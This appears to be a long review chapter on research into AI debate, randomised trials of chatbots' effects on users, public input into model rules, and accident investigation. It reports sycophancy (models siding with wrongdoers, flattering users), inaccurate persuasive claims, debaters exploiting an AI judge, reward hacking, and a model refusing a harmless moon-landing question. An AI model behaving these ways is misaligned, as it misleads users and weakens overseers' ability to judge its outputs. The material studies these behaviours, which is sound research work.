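Language models soon became good enough to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments that followed. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. In a 2023 experiment where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong. A 2024 experiment with AI debaters also hid the text from the judges, who became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive.

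People often come to a question with an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied debates about COVID-19 with judges who held differing beliefs about it. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement on subjects such as supersonic aircraft, about half of them starting with a false general belief. In the main experiment, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could explain. The best results came from combining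 several participants' answers after the debate and giving more weight to confident participants, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains are real but modest, since guessing would be right half the time. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. They also told each AI which side to argue and did not train it to win. The experiment shows that debate can help people, but it does not test whether honesty would remain the best strategy after extensive training. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training through debate reduced reward hacking, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in an AI judge.

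Results with AI judges only partly support the threshold idea. Debate reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, as one would expect of a weak judge, and raised GPT-5.2's from 84.8% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4 began with about the same accuracy as GPT-5.2 and did not improve, so a judge's initial accuracy does not by itself determine whether debate will help. The difference in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate was the most successful, but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

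### Whether social scientists answered the call

Social scientists have only partly answered Irving and Askell's call. Six years later, *Confirmation bias* (2025) observed that researchers had studied people's deference to machines extensively in other settings but rarely in scalable oversight. That year, Irving published a list of open questions in cognitive science for a research programme at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Much of the existing work uses social science methods but is not led by social scientists. Carro and colleagues drew on psychological research into group judgement, but most of the institutions they list specialise in computing or AI, and only two of the 17 authors list a neuroscience institute.

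Research on human subjects is slow and expensive, which makes AI judges an attractive substitute, but experiments with AI judges are a poor guide to how human judges will perform. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models, and found that debate helped the people but did not consistently help the models.

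## Experiments on how AI affects its users

Language models are also poor stand-ins for people when researchers want to know whether a chatbot harms its users. Most safety tests involve no users. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, measures a model's output. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped answering his sister's calls, and it replies that he is right to put himself first. Researchers can use a benchmark to classify that reply as flattery, but not to find out whether he believes it or would otherwise have called her back. For that, they need a randomised trial that randomly assigns people to the flattering chatbot or a different one.

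The underlying problem is construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents from every discipline wanted more evidence about AI's effects on people, and several technical researchers complained that a single score cannot capture harm. Even so, technical researchers tended to value research on people less than the others did. The survey may overstate enthusiasm for such research because people who already do it had more reason to take part.

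### Political persuasion

The largest trials so far concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, people moved an average of 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side. Among those who talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the change remained a month later.

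Telling AI models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and the more checkable claims a model made, the more it tended to persuade. Giving models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each voter, which many people fear, added only 0.43 points.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time when told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. False claims did not themselves seem to make a model more persuasive, because a model told to invent facts persuaded no better than one told to use real ones.

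Developers outside large companies can also build persuasive AI. The researchers trained a second program to predict which of twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most. Choosing replies with this program raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards that only large developers apply would not cover such a model.

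In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well newer models and several groups of people could persuade others. The people could win cash prizes. One group was debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
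|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

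All these conversations took place in writing, which favors a chatbot because it can produce 294 words almost instantly, while a human debater takes 95 seconds to write 54. Canvassers normally talk to voters in person or by telephone. The participants had also signed up for paid research, so it is unclear how many voters would choose to spend nine minutes discussing transport policy with a chatbot.

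### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Some people use chatbots for company, and a single conversation reveals little about how that affects them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which paired a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

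People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, and those whose month went badly may have turned to the chatbot for that reason. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not rule out this explanation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

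The randomised comparisons gave less dramatic results. After adjustment for time spent, people using either voice were slightly less lonely than people using text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the experiment changed can distort the comparison.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern of internal activity in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, such as by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1), with the unaltered model at 0. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults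 to one version for short conversations every weekday over four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and they expressed more interest in seeking AI companionship in the future. Emotional and social health were the same in both groups, within a narrow margin of error.

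Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern seen in addiction. Of all participants, 23% showed this pattern. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show it. If the conversations were also about emotional matters, the estimate was one more for every 11 people. These results are trends in participants' own ratings over four weeks, not diagnoses.

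Human raters usually judge a chatbot's reply after one short exchange, when warmth seems most attractive. Because that appeal fades, a developer who trains a model on those ratings will make it warmer than its regular users would want after a month.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it was. They gave eleven models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that each of these writers was in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

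They then tested the effect on people in three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and rated its answers more highly. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel.

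*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found related effects on political opinions. In three experiments using four models, 3,285 people discussed subjects such as gun control and abortion with chatbots. The flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more confident in those views. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, these chatbots also improved people's opinions of themselves.

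Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done, so the difference between the groups could mean that flattery made people stubborn, that criticism made them sorry, or both. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot for comparison and found small effects. The main trial randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the chatbot's advice over that of friends and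 family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

The other three main outcomes showed no clear difference. Flattered users felt just as well understood by other people, were just as humble about their own opinions, and did not rate themselves significantly higher than average. The last finding conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' result. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, users blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one flattering conversation than after a neutral one. This suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot, but the evidence is inconclusive because blaming someone and refusing to apologise are different outcomes.

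All three teams agree that people like being flattered. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them. A company that follows its customers' preferences therefore has little reason to remove the flattery.

### Uplift trials

AI can also endanger people who never use it, by helping a user do something harmful. An uplift trial measures how much AI adds to what a person can do. Researchers give one group an AI system and another group only ordinary resources, such as internet search. If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second complete a task, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The trial of doctors with and without GPT-4 had the same design.

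Developers and governments use uplift trials to judge whether a model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon, usually by testing people on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Models score highly on written biology tests, but that does not always mean they help people do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks in summer 2025. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with internet search alone. However, the AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

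Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed people who run such trials and found several threats to their validity:

- Models change quickly. A developer may update a model halfway through a trial, so that early and late participants use different systems.
- The baseline moves. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a group with "only" internet search may be using AI too.
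- Participants differ in how well they use AI, and they improve with practice. A trial of beginners may underestimate what the same people could do a year later.
- Real settings are hard to seal off. Someone in the control group can ask a chatbot for help at home, which makes the measured uplift too small.

Most of these problems would hide uplift, so a finding of "no effect" is less trustworthy than it would be in a drug trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, adds that participants often use the AI less than researchers expect, though some rely on it too much. Training both groups in AI tools reduces this problem. To learn the most a model could contribute, researchers may also need a version without its usual safeguards, which normally only the developer can supply.

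*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on the rules medical researchers follow when planning and reporting trials.

### From findings to safeguards

Few of these experiments have visibly changed a product or a law. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it flattered them. The experiments on sycophancy appeared months later. Also in April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks tracked under its main safety policy. Hackenburg and colleagues released the results of their persuasion trials, which involved 76,977 people, three months later.

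Of these experiments, Fang and colleagues' trial has the closest link to a safeguard. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The trial probably influenced that decision, since OpenAI employees had helped run it, but the company was also under pressure after the deaths of several users.

California passed the best-known law on companion chatbots, which are systems designed to meet a user's social needs. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, two months before Fang and colleagues published, and the deaths of teenagers featured far more in the debate than any experiment. Since 1 January 2026, a company offering such a chatbot in California must:

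- tell users that it is AI, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human;
- have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to keep it from showing minors sexually explicit images.

Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Starting in July 2027, companies must also file annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and these reports could give researchers data they now lack. New York has required reminders every three hours for adults as well as minors since November 2025.

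The three-hour interval has little support in the trials. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Kirk and colleagues found growing attachment in people who talked for five to ten minutes a day. A reminder after three hours would have reached almost no one in either trial. It might still help a teenager who talks to a chatbot all night, but neither trial included minors or many people who used a chatbot that much.

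### Tests of labels, limits and other safeguards

Laws often require labels because they are cheap and do not change the product. Cheng and colleagues tested a label by telling half of 801 people that a reply came from an AI system and the other half that it came from a person. The AI label lowered people's trust in the advice and their opinion of its quality. It did not significantly change how far flattery affected their judgement of the quarrel or their willingness to make amends. They cite an earlier experiment in which labels also failed to make AI-written messages less persuasive. Knowing that they are talking to a machine does not protect people much, though they may have a right to know it.

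Other simple measures have worked poorly. Making the chatbot sound less human had no significant effect on people's judgements in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations, but this did little to reduce its appeal. Letting users choose a style does not solve the problem either, since most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose flattery after trying the alternatives.

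Changes to the chatbot's behaviour look more promising. Kirk and colleagues' participants gradually came to like the colder versions, and over the month they found them as helpful as the warm ones. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a human debater, which cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points and left it level with the coached debaters. They were looking for the source of the AI's advantage, but the result also suggests that limiting length and speed could work as a safeguard. This would be unpopular, because people value chatbots for quick and detailed answers.

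Limits on use have the weakest evidence. In November 2025 the companion service Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters, after lawsuits over the deaths of young users. The case for a daily limit on adults rests mostly on the link between heavy use and loneliness, but either may cause the other. A trial could settle this by randomly capping some people's daily minutes and following all participants for several months. Warnings need trials too, and Ibrahim and colleagues list warnings about long-term effects among the measures researchers should test next.

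### One study's timeline

Trials take time, and developers replace their models while researchers are still writing up the results. The trials on political persuasion from 2025 are a fairly fast example:

| Date | The study | The models |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | | OpenAI releases the older version of GPT-4o |
| December 2024 | Data collection begins | |
| February 2025 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 and xAI releases Grok 3 |
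| March 2025 | | OpenAI releases the newer version of GPT-4o |
| May 2025 | Data collection ends | |
| July 2025 | The researchers post a preprint | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4.5 from its programming interface |
| August 2025 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| December 2025 | *Science* publishes the study | |
| June 2026 | A follow-up appears | It tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |

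The newest model in the study was less than seven weeks old when data collection ended. When *Science* published the results, the model was eight months old and its successor had been on sale for four months.

Research can improve during the delay before journal publication. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted a preprint about sycophancy in October 2025 with two experiments on 1,604 people. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 added a third experiment, the test of labels. Delays can also occur before a trial starts. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

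How much this matters depends on whether a finding is mainly about people or about a particular model. People change their minds when a chatbot gives them many relevant facts. This finding is largely about people, and it held up in the 2026 experiments with newer models. The size of the effect varies more from model to model. In the 2025 trials, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by about 3 points, more than the researchers expected from training a model with ten times as much computing power.

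The same distinction applies to sycophancy. People will probably still enjoy flattery from next year's models, but the finding that models sided with the wrongdoer in 51% of quarrels describes only the eleven models tested. Researchers must repeat that measurement for each new model, which is inexpensive because it needs no human participants.

Uplift results go out of date fastest because they measure how much a particular model helps people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) used OpenAI's o1, which was already a year old. A finding that an old model gave novices little help is weak evidence that a more capable one would also give little.

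A trial's results can stay useful for longer if it varies a behaviour instead of comparing products. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same warmth scale as their five experimental versions. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, and scores had been rising each year. Attachment was strongest at around 0.5. A developer can score a new model on this scale in an afternoon and get an early warning of how attached its users may become, although only another trial could confirm it.

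## Public participation in setting rules for AI

A trial can show that a warmer chatbot makes its users more attached to it, but not how warm a chatbot should be. Someone has to decide that, and also whether it should give medical advice, criticise a politician or write a pupil's essay. Developers currently make most of these decisions. OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, and Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written "constitution". Neither company was elected, and their users disagree about politics, religion and much else.

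Researchers often do not specify whose values they mean. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators read the abstracts to identify the behaviour each paper was aiming for, and the label they used most was "underspecified". Many papers also did not define which population's judgement should count.

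### Consultation, deliberation and binding decisions

In a consultation, an organisation asks people for their views and then makes its own decision. In deliberation, participants hear one another's reasons and can change their minds. Participants' decision is binding if the organisation must follow it.

A public process may involve deliberation, a binding decision or both. Voters in a referendum may make a binding decision after little discussion, while a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people meet to discuss an issue, may deliberate for months and produce only advice. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defines a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and ultimately decides the outcome transparently. This is a high standard, and the best-known experiments with AI meet only parts of it.

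### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a language model on rules written by members of the public. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges possible answers against written principles and the developer trains it to give answers that fit them better. The public could therefore state rules in ordinary language instead of rating thousands of answers. The process had six steps:

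1. **Recruit a sample.** A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and location, though the researchers could not match them by race. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. **Collect statements and votes.** Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
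3. **Cluster opinions.** Software placed people who voted alike close together on a map and divided them into two groups.
4. **Select statements.** The researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement to give each statement a score for "group-aware consensus". They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) would have just missed it.
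5. **Write principles.** The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. **Train the model.** They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The two models performed similarly on most tests:

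| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

Elo points, a measure taken from chess ratings, summarise here which model's answers people preferred. A 22-point lead means people preferred that model's answers in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent on harmlessness, but the 22-point difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

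The researchers also wrote questions to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Neither these examples nor the test scores show how closely the public model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow specific principles.

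The exercise was a consultation, because participants voted on statements without discussing them and the researchers made many of the important choices. They set the cutoff, and they removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do this. Selecting for consensus also leaves out statements that divide people, although a developer may most need guidance on those issues.

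### Majority and consensus

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the scoring was stricter, because a statement needed at least 72.3% support in both groups. This requirement protects only the groups that the software identifies. If people with a particular disability make up 2% of each group, they cannot block a principle that harms them.

Suppose 100 people have to choose between a rule that a school's chatbot gives full answers to homework questions and a rule that it gives only hints. The pupils and parents rank full answers first, and the teachers rank hints first. The organisers also ask whether people could accept each rule, and some could accept both and others neither.

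| Group | People | First choice | Could accept full answers | Could accept hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 50 | Full answers | 90% | 60% |
| Parents | 40 | Full answers | 80% | 60% |
| Teachers | 10 | Hints | 10% | 90% |

Full answers win a majority vote by 90 to 10. Under group-aware consensus, full answers score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 and hints score 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324, so hints win.

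If the software instead puts parents and teachers in a single group of 50, 66% of that group (33 people) could accept full answers, and the same share could accept hints. Full answers then score 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.594 and hints score 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.396, so full answers win although nobody has changed their mind. The number of groups, which is a technical setting, can therefore decide the outcome.

### OpenAI's grants

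In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to set rules for AI, each involving at least 500 people. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one team found that every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and that majority voting produced rules these people strongly opposed. The same team looked for rules that different political groups could support, and every guideline it developed with American participants had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

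Several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single vote may be a poor basis for a lasting rule. Most teams struggled to recruit people with little internet access, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. In the Philippines, speech recognition software transcribed local languages badly, which made it harder to use what people said in discussions.

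### Preferences across countries

Collective Constitutional AI involved only Americans, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) drew on 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, choosing their own topics and rating the models' answers. They also described their values.

The results varied with who was rating and what they discussed. One small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, though some such shifts may be due to chance because rankings from small samples were unstable. Americans who saw the most popular model's answer beside three others chose it 45% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but means that no model was most people's favourite.

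The researchers also simulated letting different panels of 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. An all-white panel's choice suited the population better on average than a representative panel's did, but it left non-white people worse off. PRISM's own sample was limited to English speakers whom the researchers recruited through an online work platform.

### The Habermas Machine

PRISM recorded each person's preferences separately, but people might have changed their minds after hearing from others. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help people consider each other's views. It is designed to find common ground, unlike AI systems trained through debate.

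In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system for writing group statements, usually on groups of about five people. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading drafts. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system then wrote revised versions for another vote.

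The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, most of them recruited online. In the comparison with human mediators, 439 participants in 75 groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result does not show that the AI is better than a professional mediator.

Groups also became less divided. The gap between the percentages on each side of a question grew by about eight points on average, so a group split 60–40 would end up at about 64–36. People who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. However, views also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests that the mediation mattered more than whether a person or an AI did it.

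People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the system gave their opinions a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. A representative sample of 200 people later went through the same process, meeting online for an hour a week for three weeks. Their support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, while their views on Brexit did not change. These participants heard no expert evidence, and the system cannot check facts, so a group that starts with false information may agree on a false statement.

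Some philosophers and political scientists object to designing AI systems to maximise agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that this goal may conflict with deliberation, in which people should reason freely together. Others worry that such tools turn political conflicts into technical problems. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

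Researchers have recently asked whether AI could let far more people take part in deliberation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) starts from the political scientist James Fishkin's observation that it is hard to combine mass participation, political equality and careful discussion. A language model can read thousands of opinions quickly, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves participants time, but they lose the chance to change their minds through discussion, which is one of the main benefits of deliberation. The representatives might also misstate their users' views, particularly those of people who do not write in standard English.

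### Does public input bind OpenAI?

After the grants, OpenAI set up a team to bring public input into its models. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several difficult requests. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec matches the participants' views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

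OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and the company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. When OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, it still wrote the document and set the boundaries itself, according to the company's explanation reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Public input therefore does not bind OpenAI, though Daly's *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026) notes that the company has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI.

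Anthropic was also free to choose what to use from its public experiment. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it had added one principle from the experiment, on accessibility for disabled people.

### Participation without power

Critics use the term "participation washing" for exercises that make an organisation's decisions look legitimate without giving participants any power over them. Governments do this too. In 2019 President Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' assembly on climate "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The assembly's members later gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals.

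AI developers have asked the public how a chatbot should answer, but rarely whether to build or release a more powerful one. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials make those larger decisions in private, without political accountability. The PRISM paper calls participation in its own project "thin" because the people whose feedback improves AI models do not usually share in the profits.

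The organisers accept much of this criticism. When OpenAI launched the grants, it listed participation washing as a risk, said the experiments were not meant to be binding for now, and described them as a complement to government regulation. Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover decisions about how companies are run and could distract from them. They published their data so others could check their choices, and do not claim that their participants speak for the American public.

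OpenAI also says it keeps the final decision because participants judged individual answers and had little reason to consider wider dangers, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate voters on a large scale. People's preference for flattering chatbots supports this caution. But the argument applies mainly to binding a company to quick, uninformed votes, and less to binding it to the decisions of an assembly that has heard evidence and discussed the risks.

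In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes an assembly that would represent people from around the world and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would prevent a company from choosing the questions or filtering the answers, but the assembly would still need a government or a company to carry out its decisions.

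A developer could take a smaller step without any new institution. Before consulting the public, it could promise either to adopt every proposal that reaches a set level of support or to publish its reasons for refusing. US federal agencies must respond to significant public comments when they make rules, and a court can overturn a rule if they do not. A company's promise would be harder to enforce, but participants could see when the company broke it.

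## Incident reports, investigations and liability

Even a rule that the public helped write will sometimes fail to prevent harm. Someone then has to find out what went wrong, warn others and compensate the victims. Airlines and nuclear operators have decades of practice at this, and much of what researchers know about how safeguards fail comes from studying disasters in such industries.

### What researchers learned from disasters

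The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the design of some systems makes accidents inevitable. Their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and faults spread too fast for anyone to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a stuck valve, a misleading indicator light and valves that workers had left closed after maintenance combined to melt part of the reactor's core.

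The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986, killing seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets. Because those shuttles returned safely, managers came to accept the damage. They launched *Challenger* in cold weather even though some engineers had warned that the seals might fail. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance.

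Nancy Leveson, an engineer, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts using her approach start with a loss to avoid, identify the conditions that could lead to it, and ask whether the people and software in charge have the information and authority to prevent those conditions. On this view, an accident can have causes far from the machine. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured patients, partly because operators and regulators trusted its design and discounted early reports of trouble.

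Perrow thought society should abandon a few technologies, including nuclear power, because no organisation could run them safely. Leveson, by contrast, thinks engineers can often remove the hazard through better design.

Standard risk calculations, which give each possible accident a likelihood and a consequence, leave most of this out. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed methods for evaluating risk and found none whose formula included the fit between people, technology and organisation. They propose multiplying the usual result by a number between 0 and 2, where anything above 1 means that a poor fit increases the risk. Adding monitoring software to a plant would then lower the calculated risk less if nobody had trained the operators to respond to its alarms. The proposal does not yet include a tested way to calculate the number.

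### *Unsafe at any AUC*

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply these ideas to AI. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety, and AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy. They argue that AI developers have not learned six lessons from earlier disasters:

- Organisations underestimate risk, for instance by treating a good test score as proof of safety.
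- Pay and promotion reward growth more than caution.
- Constant rush uses up safety margins.
- Employees hide bad news.
- Parts that each work correctly can still combine to cause an accident.
- Companies pass responsibility down to operators and users.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the woman.

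Their strongest criticism is that many audits and documents are "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", which organisations perform without checking whether they make anyone safer. New York's audits with randomly generated scores fit that description. But companies reduced their error rates after *Gender Shades*, and factories in Gujarat cut their pollution when auditors no longer depended on them for payment. So audits can work, and the criticism is fairest where nobody has to act on the results.

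The remedies that Kroll and colleagues favour also need testing. They want critics to have the power to delay a project, but they cite experiments in which appointing someone to argue the opposing side had little effect. Much of their evidence comes from case studies of disasters. Many organisations that rush their staff never have a disaster, so these cases cannot show how much each failing raises the risk.

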